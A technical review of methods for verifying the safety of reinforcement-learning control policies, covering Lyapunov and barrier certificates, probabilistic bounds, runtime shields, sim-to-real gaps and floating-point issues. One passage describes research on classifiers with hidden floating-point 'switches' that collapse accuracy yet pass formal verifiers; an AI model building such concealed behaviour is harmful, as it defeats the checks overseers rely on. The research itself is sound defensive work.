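Without discounting, γ is 1 and J falls by ℓ(s) at every step. With discounting, J falls only if ℓ(s) is greater than (1 − γ)·J(s), which is a weighted average of the present and future costs. J therefore rises whenever the costs ahead are high enough compared with the present one. Suppose the cost is 1 now, 5 at the next step and 0 afterwards. J then rises from 3.5 to 5 if γ = 0.5, but falls from 5.5 to 5 if γ = 0.9.

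An optimal policy can even be unstable. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, take up an example from earlier work in which the state doubles at each step unless the policy acts:

s′ = 2s + u, with cost s² + u²

The optimal policy brings the state to 0 only if γ is above 1/3. With γ = 0.2, the published formula gives s′ ≈ 1.38s, so the state diverges. This policy still minimizes the discounted cost, because control adds to the cost immediately and discounting gives little weight to distant consequences.

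Long and colleagues make two changes. They add a trained correction to the value function, and they let V rise temporarily as long as a weighted average over the next M steps is lower than its present value:

(σ₁V(s₁) + σ₂V(s₂) + … + σ_M·V(s_M)) / M < V(s), where the weights σ average at least 1.

Suppose V is 5 now, 6 at the next step and 3 at the step after that, and the weights are 0.4 and 1.6. The weighted average is (0.4 × 6 + 1.6 × 3)/2 = 3.6, which is less than 5, so the condition holds even though V rises first. When the condition holds, at least one of the next M values must be below the present one, and repeating the argument from that state brings V down to 0.

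For the doubling example, an older general test could prove stability only for γ above 0.809. Averaging over two steps lowers this to 0.623, and longer averages approach the true limit of 1/3. But the example does little to show that the new condition is needed. Its value function is a positive multiple of s², which is already an ordinary Lyapunov function whenever the loop is stable, though the older test was too conservative to show this.

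A pendulum with a weak motor is a better example, because it has to swing away from its goal to gain speed. Long and colleagues took finished policies from three algorithms and trained V and the weights over 15 steps. The condition held at all 10,000 random states they tested. For a pole that swings up on a cart, it held for two algorithms at a million states with M = 20. These tests only sample the states, though Long and colleagues describe them as certifying the policies' stability. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of the pendulum's states could still violate the condition, and a small violating region matters if many runs pass through it. The tests also leave out a ball around the goal, because trained policies tend to stop near the goal rather than at it.

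They did obtain formal proofs for controllers trained together with V, using fixed weights and α,β-CROWN.

| System | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

The numbers are volumes of the proved regions, so looking three steps ahead doubles the region for the pendulum but adds only about 10% for the other two. The solver takes longer because it has to bound every intermediate state. The safety guarantee is also weaker, because a run may leave the proved region and come back, which an ordinary Lyapunov function rules out. The proof must therefore also show that the run stays within acceptable limits while it is outside the region.

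### How large a system the proofs can handle

Yang and colleagues reached eight dimensions in 2024, and work from 2026 shows little sign of a large increase. The Lyapunov problem that Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 solver competition is again the quadrotor in a plane. Its controller comes from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), a follow-up to Yang and colleagues' work. The competition version replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network that approximates them, so a proof applies to the approximation. Each question covers only a ring of states between two levels of V. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports faster proofs on six systems under disturbances, but calls very high-dimensional systems a fundamental challenge. Yarbrough and colleagues say that their method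 proves stability for systems that current solvers cannot verify.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, verification took 120 times as long for the six-dimensional quadrotor as for the two-dimensional pendulum, and about 340 times as long for eight dimensions as for four. This suggests that the time grows by a factor of three or four per dimension, although the tasks differ in other ways. A real drone has at least 12 state variables, so at a factor of four, the 8.9-hour proof would grow to about three months, even for a very small network. Long and colleagues, who reuse Yang and colleagues' designs, list two layers of eight units for the quadrotor's controller, while the Delft racing drone uses three layers of 64.

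### Verify a finished agent or train one for the proof

Verifying a finished agent doesn't change it, so its performance and test record still apply. This can work for small systems. Bacci and colleagues found invariants for finished PPO agents, and Zhi and colleagues search for barrier certificates for trained policies on four classic control tasks. Zhi and colleagues also offer a version that examines several steps at once, which cut the verification effort by 25% on average. But with either method, a failed search doesn't show that the agent is unsafe. And if the agent does break the specification, as the original spacecraft agent did, no certificate exists and the agent has to change.

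Training the policy for the proof avoids this dead end, because every counterexample can be used to correct the policy as well as the certificate. The largest proofs above were all produced this way. Nobody has properly measured how much this training reduces performance. Yang and colleagues' training objective rewards a large proved region and small weights, with no term for speed or energy. Mandal and colleagues compare their verified spacecraft controllers by success rate and computing time, not by how fast they dock or how much fuel they burn.

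The spacecraft example does show one indirect drawback of verification, which is that it limits the size of the network. Under ordinary training, the agent with layers of 64 units passed all 4,000 tests, while those with 16 and 32 units broke the speed limit in 70% and 95% of them. The team still had to choose 20 units to keep the proof computationally feasible, and relied on the counterexamples to recover the safety that the larger network had learned without them. For a task this small the tradeoff is worthwhile, because 4,000 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.07%, while the proof rules out every failure in the model. The method isn't yet an option for a racing drone or a walking robot, because a network small enough to verify may be too small to do the job.

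## Probabilistic guarantees and runtime shields

An engineer who can't prove that an agent never fails can try to prove that it seldom fails. Another option is to leave the network unverified and put a simpler component between it and the motors to block any action that could lead to a violation. Both guarantees rest on assumptions. A claim such as "safe with probability 99%" means little unless we know whether the policy's random choices, the sensor noise or the starting state varies from run to run.

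### Policies that choose at random

Many trained policies output a probability for each action and then draw one action at random. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bound the chance that such a policy reaches an unsafe state within k steps. The probability ranges only over the policy's random draws, and the bound holds for every allowed start. The method needs exact equations of motion with no randomness of their own. It extends the polyhedra from Bacci's earlier work:

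1. Group the starting states into polyhedra.
2. For each group, use a constraint solver to find the lowest and highest probability with which the network might choose each action.
3. If these two numbers are too far apart, split the group and repeat step 2.
4. For each action, compute a polyhedron that contains all the next states. Continue from there for k steps.
5. Find the highest failure probability that the computed ranges allow.

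Suppose a random version of the policy in the one-dimensional example always pushes with full force, outwards with a probability of 1% to 3%, depending on the state, and otherwise inwards. From any state between 2.2 and 2.5, one outward push puts the state above 3.1, where the motor can't bring it back. A run that starts at 2.49 can stay in this range for ten steps. The method uses the 3% maximum for every step, so it bounds the chance of an outward push in that time at 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%. If the probability is 1% throughout that run, the actual chance is about 10%. Smaller groups of states would give a closer bound.

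Bacci and Parker tested agents with two layers of 32 or 64 units. The loosest and tightest bounds in the table differ only in the polyhedra's shape and the method's settings.

| Task | Steps covered | Loosest bound on failure | Tightest bound | Time for tightest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, wide range of starts | 20 | 63% | 0% | 33 min |
| Follow a car | 7 | 62% | 3.1% | 152 min |
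| Balance a pendulum | 6 | 5.7% | 5.7% | 69 min |

These are typically the longest horizons that the method could handle in three hours, and they are very short. As in Bacci's earlier car-following task, the published starting states include some from which the agent can't avoid a crash. If it starts 3 metres behind the other car and 4 metres per second faster, it crashes after about 0.84 seconds even at full braking. The 3.1% bound can hold only if seven steps take less time than that.

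*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds the Markov chain that one policy induces in a Markov decision process. This is practical when a computer can list all the states.

### Barrier certificates for noisy sensors

Zhi and colleagues also have a probabilistic version of their barrier certificates. Here the policy is deterministic, but random noise disturbs each sensor reading. The function B must satisfy

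B(s) ≥ 0 for every state,

B(s) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state,

E[B(s′)] ≤ B(s) for every state that is not unsafe,

where E is the average over the noise. The probability that a run from s(0) stays safe forever is then at least 1 − B(s(0)).

B behaves like the money of a gambler who can't go into debt and whose game is never favourable. A gambler who starts with 5 cents reaches a dollar with probability at most 5%, because a higher chance would make the average outcome exceed 5 cents. Likewise, a system that starts where B = 0.05 stays safe with probability at least 95%.

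The probability is over sensor noise that is drawn anew at each step from a known distribution. A sensor with a constant offset violates this assumption because its errors never average out. Zhi and colleagues' stricter certificate requires the barrier condition to hold for every possible noise value, so it covers a constant offset within the stated range.

For a pole balanced on a cart with noise of up to 0.01 in each variable, the search for a strict one-step certificate failed, but a two-step version proved the system safe. With noise of up to 0.03, 207 simulated runs failed, so no strict certificate could exist. Finding a probabilistic lower bound for the cart took 39 minutes on average. The two-step version is faster, but if the certificate's value B is 0.05 at the start, it guarantees a safety probability of at most 90% instead of 95%.

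Under heavy noise, the probability of staying safe forever can fall to zero. B is then allowed to rise by a small average amount c per step, and the guaranteed probability of staying safe for T steps becomes 1 − B(s(0)) − cT. With B(s(0)) = 0.02 and c = 0.0001, this is 93% for 500 steps and zero for 9,800 steps. The bounds that Zhi and colleagues plot are averages over 10,000 random starts, so the bound for a particular start may be lower.

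### Conformal prediction and what a new policy breaks

Conformal prediction needs no equations of motion, only recorded runs. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the standard recipe, which works as follows for whole runs:

1. Choose a score for a run, such as its greatest distance from the goal.
2. Record n runs and sort their scores.
3. Take the k-th smallest score as a threshold, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

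A new run's score then exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. For example, with 99 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the new run comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and five of those places are above the threshold.

The 5% probability is taken over both the recorded runs and the new one. A tester who happens to record 99 easy runs will get a threshold that is too low. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stronger version that limits the chance of this, but that version requires the scores to be independent and drawn from the same distribution.

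Successive moments of one run are strongly related, so each run should contribute only one score. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this for two-armed robots and raises an alarm when a run's score exceeds a threshold set using only successful runs. This threshold limits how often a successful run triggers a false alarm, but not how often a failure goes unnoticed. The paper also warns that hardware wear and sensor drift change the distribution, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold after deployment.

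One can bound the failure rate itself by counting failures in test runs. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this for policies that hand over to a safety controller near danger. If k of N runs from independent starts fail, the probability of safety follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. For 1,000 runs without a failure, this gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, the same as the rule of three. Five failures raise the limit to about 1%. Like the rule of three, this method requires starts drawn from the distribution that the agent will meet in use.

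Retraining the policy breaks these guarantees even if the starts stay the same. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the starts are spread evenly over [−2, 2]. Under the original policy, every run moves towards the goal from its first step, so its greatest distance from the goal is its starting distance, and 99 runs give a threshold of about 1.9. Suppose the policy is then retrained to save energy and never pushes harder than 0.3. Runs that start more than 1.5 from the goal now crash, so one run in four exceeds the threshold instead of one in twenty.

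The simplest remedy is to record new runs after every policy change. This may not be enough on shared roads, because other road users react to the new policy and so change the data again. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) therefore alternates between recalibration and deployment until the process converges.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead limits how far the new policy may depart from the old one. If no run is more than twice as likely under the new policy as under the old one, an event's probability can rise from 5% to at most 10%. The method adjusts this maximum ratio. Such a limit makes sense only for policies with some randomness. The energy-saving policy above is deterministic, and many of its runs could never have occurred under the old policy, so the ratio has no finite bound.

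### Shields built from temporal logic

A shield checks every action at run time. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one from a safety specification in temporal logic and a coarse, finite model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment and the agent take turns, and the agent loses if the state ever becomes unsafe. A computer can solve such a game in advance:

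1. List all the safe states of the finite model.
2. Remove every state from which the environment can force the agent off the list, whatever the agent does.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.
4. At run time, allow only actions that are certain to keep the agent among the remaining states.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, and step 2 removes the states in which it is too late to brake.

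The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), which extends shields to systems with real-time requirements, requires the second kind of shield to ensure that the system satisfies the specification and to intervene only when safety would otherwise be at risk.

The finite model must allow for everything the real environment can do, but it can leave out details that don't affect safety. The work of building a shield therefore depends on the specification and this model, not on the size of the network. Even so, Marzari and colleagues note that demonstrations have mostly used small, discrete tasks.

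### Guarding an arbitrary policy

The policy in the one-dimensional example could instead be any network whose push never exceeds 0.5 in either direction. The states from −2.5 to 2.5 are recoverable, because a full push towards the goal keeps the agent within that range. The shield computes the next state, 1.2s + u, and allows the action if that state is recoverable. Otherwise, it substitutes a full push towards the goal.

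At s = 2.0, a proposed push of +0.3 would lead to 2.7, so the shield replaces it with −0.5 and the state moves to 1.9. A proposed push of −0.1 would lead to 2.3, so the shield allows it.

| State | Pushes that pass |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1.66 | all |
| 2.0 | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| 2.4 | −0.5 to −0.38 |
| 2.5 | only −0.5 |

An action that passes the shield's check leads to a recoverable state by definition. A full push toward zero from a state between 0 and 2.5 leads to a state between −0.5 and 1.2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the same holds for negative states with the signs reversed. The agent therefore never leaves the recoverable region. The proof uses only the recoverable region, the equation of motion and the motor's limit, so it holds for a network of any size, trained or untrained.

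The shield guarantees safety, but it does not guarantee that the agent reaches the goal. For example, if the agent starts at 2.0 and its policy always proposes +0.5, it will drift between 1.5 and 2.5 forever.

Replacing +0.3 with −0.5 is a harsh correction. A barrier-function filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition from the previous section, B(s′) ≤ (1 − λ)·B(s). Take B = |s| − 2.5 and λ = 0.5. At s = 2.0, B is −0.5, so B(s′) can be at most −0.25, which means |s′| ≤ 2.25. The filter therefore changes +0.3 to −0.15. It also changes −0.1 to −0.15, although −0.1 was safe. With λ = 1, it would leave −0.1 alone and change +0.3 only to +0.1, which puts the agent exactly on the boundary. With a smaller λ, the agent approaches the boundary more gradually, but the filter intervenes more often.

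Marzari and colleagues point out that if the barrier function is itself a trained network, someone has to verify it first, so the need for proof moves to the barrier function but doesn't go away.

### A backup controller for partly unknown dynamics

For a robot with many state variables, engineers may be able to verify only a simple backup controller, and only in a small region around a resting position. They can still let the agent leave this region if the backup controller could bring it back within N steps without a violation. Suppose the backup controller in the one-dimensional example is the original policy, verified only within 0.625 of the goal. The shield then accepts next states up to 1.75 from the goal with N = 5, and up to 2.20 with N = 10. Even with N = 10, it rejects the harmless move from 2.0 to 2.3.

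An early version of this method, model predictive shielding, assumes that the system's equations are known exactly and involve no randomness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) instead learns the equations from data, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. Before each action, the shield predicts the effect of that action followed by N steps of the backup controller, and draws an ellipsoid around each predicted state to cover the uncertainty. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies inside the verified region. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

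The probability in Goodall's guarantee is taken over sensor noise and outside disturbances. The shield accepts a small risk at each step, and the theorem adds these risks up. For a simulated hopping robot, a risk of 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps gives a guaranteed safety probability of 90%. The theorem assumes that every run starts in the verified region, that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct and that its predictions follow a bell curve. Verifying the backup controller also requires some knowledge of the dynamics. For the hopping robot, Goodall derived that controller from the simulator's equations.

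The bell-curve assumption failed Goodall's tests at 13 of 20 predicted steps on the harder obstacle tasks. With 5,000 samples, such tests detect even slight departures from a bell curve, so the errors may be small. But a risk of one in 10,000 depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where small departures matter most.

The ellipsoids are also too small for the published proof. Goodall sets their radius at 3.72 standard deviations, which gives a 99.99% probability of respecting one limit on one variable. A calculation made independently of the paper shows that an ellipsoid of this radius contains 99.2% of a four-variable normal distribution, but only about 76% of one with the hopping robot's 11 variables. The loss of safety is smaller than these shortfalls, because the state can leave the ellipsoid without breaking the limits the shield enforces. Still, the proof should add up the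 risks for all the limits and all the predicted steps, which the 90% figure doesn't include.

The table compares the shield with one that knows the exact equations (DMPS) and with two training methods that only limit average violations (CPO and PPO-Lagrangian). Each entry gives the average return over five training runs and, in brackets, the share of safe episodes at the end of training.

| Task | Goodall's shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
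|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Drive out of a valley | 91.3 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Avoid a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Keep to a speed limit | 23.0 (100%) | 22.8 (100%) | 22.9 (97.4%) | 22.9 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

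The shield reduces return by widely varying amounts. The loss is negligible under the speed limit, but on the moving cart the shielded agent collects only a fifth of CPO's return, while CPO fails in 2% of episodes. The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side, since CPO has no backup controller and DMPS faces no noise. The shielded agents also committed some violations early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data.

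On the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy contributed nothing to the return of 1,000. That return is the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps, and it shows that the backup controller can keep the robot upright.

### Over-caution, wrong readings and missing backups

The results for the hopping robot and the moving cart support the most common objection to shields, that they can make a learned agent too cautious to be useful. A longer look-ahead helps, but Goodall found that beyond a certain point it makes no significant difference, and the quality of the backup controller becomes the limit. Looking further ahead also takes more time. In Goodall's timing test on the cart, choosing an action took 0.75 seconds with a 5-step look-ahead and 6.5 seconds with 100 steps, which is too slow for most robots. Testing random futures instead would take even longer,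 because the shield would need about 46,000 simulated futures without a violation before every action to establish a risk below one in 10,000 with 99% confidence.

A shield also needs an accurate reading of the current state. Suppose the agent in the one-dimensional example is at 2.1 but its sensor reads 2.0. A push of +0.1 passes the check and takes the agent to 2.62, from which it can't recover. To prevent this, the shield can check every state consistent with the reading. If the error is at most 0.1, the shield must then reject any push above −0.02 at a reading of 2.0, which restricts the agent more. This check also requires a reliable bound on the error, or a known distribution like the one Goodall assumes. The camera errors that made the Delft drone crash would be hard to bound or to describe with a known distribution.

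Some tasks have no obvious safe state to return to. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. The verified region can include moving states, though, so an aircraft could circle in a holding pattern. For robots that walk or hop, Goodall describes verifying a large enough region as an open challenge. Goodall's method applies directly to moving obstacles only if their motion is known. And if every action available to an agent eventually leads to a crash, no shield can prevent the crash. The designer then has to change the task, for instance with a lower speed, a stronger motor or more room to brake.

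## Where the verified model and the real system differ

Every proof so far covers a set of equations that a real machine may not follow. In the one-dimensional example, the state drifts 20% further from the goal at each step unless the policy pushes back. Suppose the true figure is 30%, perhaps because the machine carries a heavier load. The edge of the basin is the point where the drift equals the largest push, so it moves from 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 to 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67. A run from 2.0, which was safe under the earlier proofs, now goes to 2.1, 2.23 and 2.40 and crashes at step 8. The shield from the previous section fails too, because its list of recoverable states comes from the same wrong equation.

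Outside disturbances have a similar effect. Suppose the drift is 20% after all, but gusts can move the state by up to 0.1 at each step. If every gust pushes the state away from the goal, the outer rule becomes s′ = 1.2s − 0.4, and a state at 2.0 stays there. The guarantee then covers only starting states between −2 and 2, and the agent settles only to within about 0.17 of the goal.

### Proofs over a set of models

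An engineer who doesn't know the exact drift can try to prove the specification for a whole range of drifts. Let the drift be anything from 10% to 30%, with gusts of up to 0.1. For a positive state above 0.625,

s′ ≤ 1.3s − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.3s − 0.4,

which is less than s whenever s is below 1.33. This one line covers every drift in the range, even if the drift changes from step to step. But the guaranteed region is now little more than half as wide as the original one, and it stays that small even if the real drift turns out to be 20% and the air is still. A wider set of models is more likely to contain the real machine, but it also makes the specification harder to prove.

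The range has to come from measurements, and it holds only for the conditions measured. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics. They list as an open problem whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, the closed loop or a set of possible environments. The gap between simulation and reality can be large. For example, a navigation policy from He and colleagues collided almost five times as often on a real robot as in simulation.

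### Replacing the camera with a network

Stating what the proof should cover is hard for an agent that acts on camera images, because a verifier needs a defined set of inputs to check. An engineer can write down a range of positions, but nobody can write down every combination of pixel values that looks like a runway. Adding a little noise to each pixel of a recorded image gives a set, but it leaves out changes such as different light or fresh skid marks.

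Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, found a way round this for a simulated aircraft that taxis down a runway with a camera on its wing:

1. Train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two extra numbers. The extra numbers stand for whatever else varies, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view.
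2. Feed the generated image straight into the controller. Together they form one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.
3. Divide the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bound the steering angle in each, and follow the cells forward as in the earlier proof for the car in the valley.

The proof shows that from any position on the runway, with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the aircraft is near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. Whether it ever leaves the runway is a separate question, which remains undecided when the aircraft starts near the edge with its nose pointing outwards, because it may roll off before it can turn.

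The proof applies only to images that the generator can produce. The generator's 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai et al., 2024) lists their reduction from 200 × 360 colour pixels to 8 × 16 grey ones among the simplifications that made the proof tractable. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers because the generator produced artefacts near the ends of the original range.

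Katz and colleagues tested the generator by calculating how far each training image lies from the nearest image the generator can produce. Most of the distances were small, but an exact match is unlikely, so strictly speaking the proof may not cover even the training images. Covering them would require a proof for every image within that distance of a generated one. They leave combining generated images with pixel noise to future work.

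### Braking for an obstacle

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the idea to a policy trained with deep reinforcement learning. A simulated car has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32 × 32 image, and the policy sets the brakes 20 times a second.

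A GAN's extra inputs have no direct physical meaning, so nobody can tell which weather a proof covers. The team trained a small image generator, which they call a stochastic world model, whose extra inputs are physical conditions such as the lighting. The proof allows these conditions to change at every step, so the guarantee covers both steady and rapidly changing weather. The table shows the results for the 10,000 cells of starting distances and speeds.

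| Images and method | Proved safe | Found to fail | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, from a GAN, earlier method by Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, from the same GAN, 2026 method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, from the world model, 2026 method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The 2026 method works backwards from the collision as well as forwards from the start. The backward step accounts for 3,774 of the 6,536 grey cells proved safe, including all 2,669 that the earlier method had proved. The team had analysed only three of the undecided colour cells.

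The number of failing cells is a poor measure of the policy. A cell counts as failing if a single start in it leads to a collision, and from some starts no policy could avoid one. With the published braking rates, a car at 20 metres per second needs about 25 metres to stop at full braking, so it will hit the obstacle if it starts any closer.

The most complete result also relies on the least accurate images, which come from the grey GAN. Its structural similarity to held-out camera frames is 0.449, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.823 for the colour world model. The camera frames themselves come from a driving simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their world model to the camera it replaces. The world model has inputs that change the overall look of a scene, but none for an obstruction such as a wet leaf on the lens.

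### Measuring how often perception fails

Perception networks with millions of weights are too large for most of these proofs. An alternative is to measure how often the network is wrong and verify a model of its errors. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, do this for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that guides aircraft on the ground. Using images from known positions, they count how often each true state leads to each estimate and treat these frequencies as probabilities. The probabilities and the steering rule together form a Markov chain, and a computer can calculate its chance of failure regardless of the network's size.

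TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so a single table of frequencies would describe neither condition. Watson and colleagues therefore build one chain for each condition and join them. If a bright stretch of taxiway ends in failure 1% of the time and the dark stretch after it 5% of the time, the whole route fails with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.95%. The full calculation also accounts for the aircraft's position when the light changes.

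These chains draw a fresh error at every step, which can make the result too optimistic. Suppose a crash takes three wrong readings in a row and each reading is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that three given readings are all wrong is one in a million. If the errors come from glare that lasts several seconds, that probability is close to 1%. The braking proof doesn't have this problem, because it covers every sequence of conditions, including those in which conditions never change.

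A table of frequencies also becomes inaccurate when the environment changes. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) give each probability a confidence interval and verify together all the chains whose probabilities fall within the intervals. They then use data from a new environment to calculate how likely its probabilities are to fall within them too. In one of their tests, a trained policy controls a car in a valley and receives the car's position from a camera.

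In an invented example, a network misreads 5 of 1,000 images, so the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. If a single misreading in a run of ten images causes a failure, and the errors are independent, the upper end of the interval gives a failure rate of 11%. In a new environment the network misreads 3 of 100 images. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability that the new error rate lies in the old interval is only about 3%. The 11% bound is still correct for the old environment, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from it about the new one. Peper and colleagues report the bound and this kind of probability together, so a user can see when a guarantee no longer applies.

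### Rounding and the order of addition

Even when the equations are right, the computer may not calculate the function that the verifier analysed. Most proofs treat the weights and sums as exact real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0,

because 2²⁴ + 1 has too many digits and the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1. It is also 1 in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer does the subtraction first. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many inputs they process together.

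Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built this sum into a classifier of handwritten digits as a hidden switch. One version classifies 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another detects the order in which numbers are added. On the same graphics processor with the same software, its accuracy is 0.11% when it receives images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

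They then gave five such networks to ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including a relative of α,β-CROWN. Every configuration missed the precision-based switch and the hardest order-based switch. However, none of the eight computing environments they tried triggered that order-based switch. Jia and Rinard had already shown in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee.

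These networks were sabotaged, and rounding errors have a far smaller effect in ordinary ones. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests three normally trained image classifiers. A formally verified program had certified that small changes to an image would not change its class. Murray searched for certificates that rounding errors made false, and found them only for changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. The usual test allows changes of 0.141 to 0.3, and the search found no false certificates at those sizes. Murray then added a million to every unit in one network's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and the search found 24 of the 9,549 certificates to be false.

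For a control policy, an engineer can treat rounding as one more disturbance. If rounding changes the push in the one-dimensional example by at most 0.000001, the guaranteed region shrinks from 2.5 to 2.499995. This loss is negligible, but the engineer must first prove the bound on rounding. Murray calculates such bounds for simple layered networks. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification of deployed networks to need strong assumptions about the hardware, such as a fixed order of operations. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit.

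When a policy picks from a short list of actions, rounding can change its choice if two actions score almost equally, so the proof has to allow both. In a chaotic closed loop, rounding differences also grow quickly, so the same test may run quite differently on two computers.

### Memory, several agents and attention

A network with memory chooses its action from the current observation and a list of numbers, its hidden state, that it carries from one decision to the next. Verification therefore requires knowing which hidden states can occur. Suppose the policy in the one-dimensional example also remembers the previous position. A tool that lets both positions range freely over [−2.5, 2.5] will include the case where the agent is at 2 and was at −2 one step earlier. This can't happen, because one step from −2 leads to a position between −2.9 and −1.9. If the policy does something dangerous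 in that case, the tool reports a fault that no run could reach.

Nobody knows how to describe exactly which combinations of values a hidden state with hundreds of numbers can reach. Marzari and colleagues explain that most existing methods check a fixed number of steps and allow only small changes to the inputs. Others assume known dynamics or turn the memory into a finite list of states, which grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. Even with a perfect test for which hidden states can occur, finding all the unsafe ones would be at least as hard as the counting problem involved in mapping unsafe inputs.

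Checking each agent separately can miss failures that arise when several agents act together. Two robots may each obey the rule "enter the corridor only if it is empty" and still collide after entering from opposite ends at the same moment. Checking the agents jointly is hard because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Marzari and colleagues define a team's failure as a violation by at least one agent, which makes separate checks possible, but they leave open when such checks are enough. Manganaris and colleagues describe contracts in which each agent guarantees some behaviour, assuming the others keep their own guarantees. In the corridor, a contract could give one end priority. Nobody has yet applied such contracts to learned policies at the scale needed for practical robots.

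Large policies increasingly use transformers, which rely on attention, an operation that takes a weighted average of its inputs with weights that depend on those inputs. This average is hard to bound. With two inputs, the weights might be w and 1 − w, which always add up to 1, but a tool that uses only the fact that each weight lies between 0 and 1 must allow for any total from 0 to 2. Akinwande and colleagues measured the effect by fitting three different perception networks to their braking car and counting the cells they could prove safe for each network in a total of about 10 GPU-hours.

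| Perception network | Weights | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Full size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

Among networks of about the same size and accuracy, using attention cuts the number of proofs by more than half. The full-size network is more than twice as accurate as the convolutional one but gets a twelfth as many proofs. The colour results in the previous table use the convolutional network, so the team verified a car with less accurate vision than the original benchmark's. Manganaris and colleagues expect research on transformers and on diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, to offer somewhat weaker guarantees in return for scale.

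### Agents that write text and use tools

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that browse websites, run programs and send messages. Verifying such an agent as a closed loop would require a state space, a transition function and an unsafe set, and researchers have not agreed on any of them.

The text a language model has read so far is a well-defined state, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500,000 possible texts. The rest of the state lies outside the model, in files, databases and what other people know. The transition function would have to predict what a website returns or how a customer replies. The unsafe set is the hardest to define, because the same command to delete a file may remove clutter or the only copy of someone's accounts.

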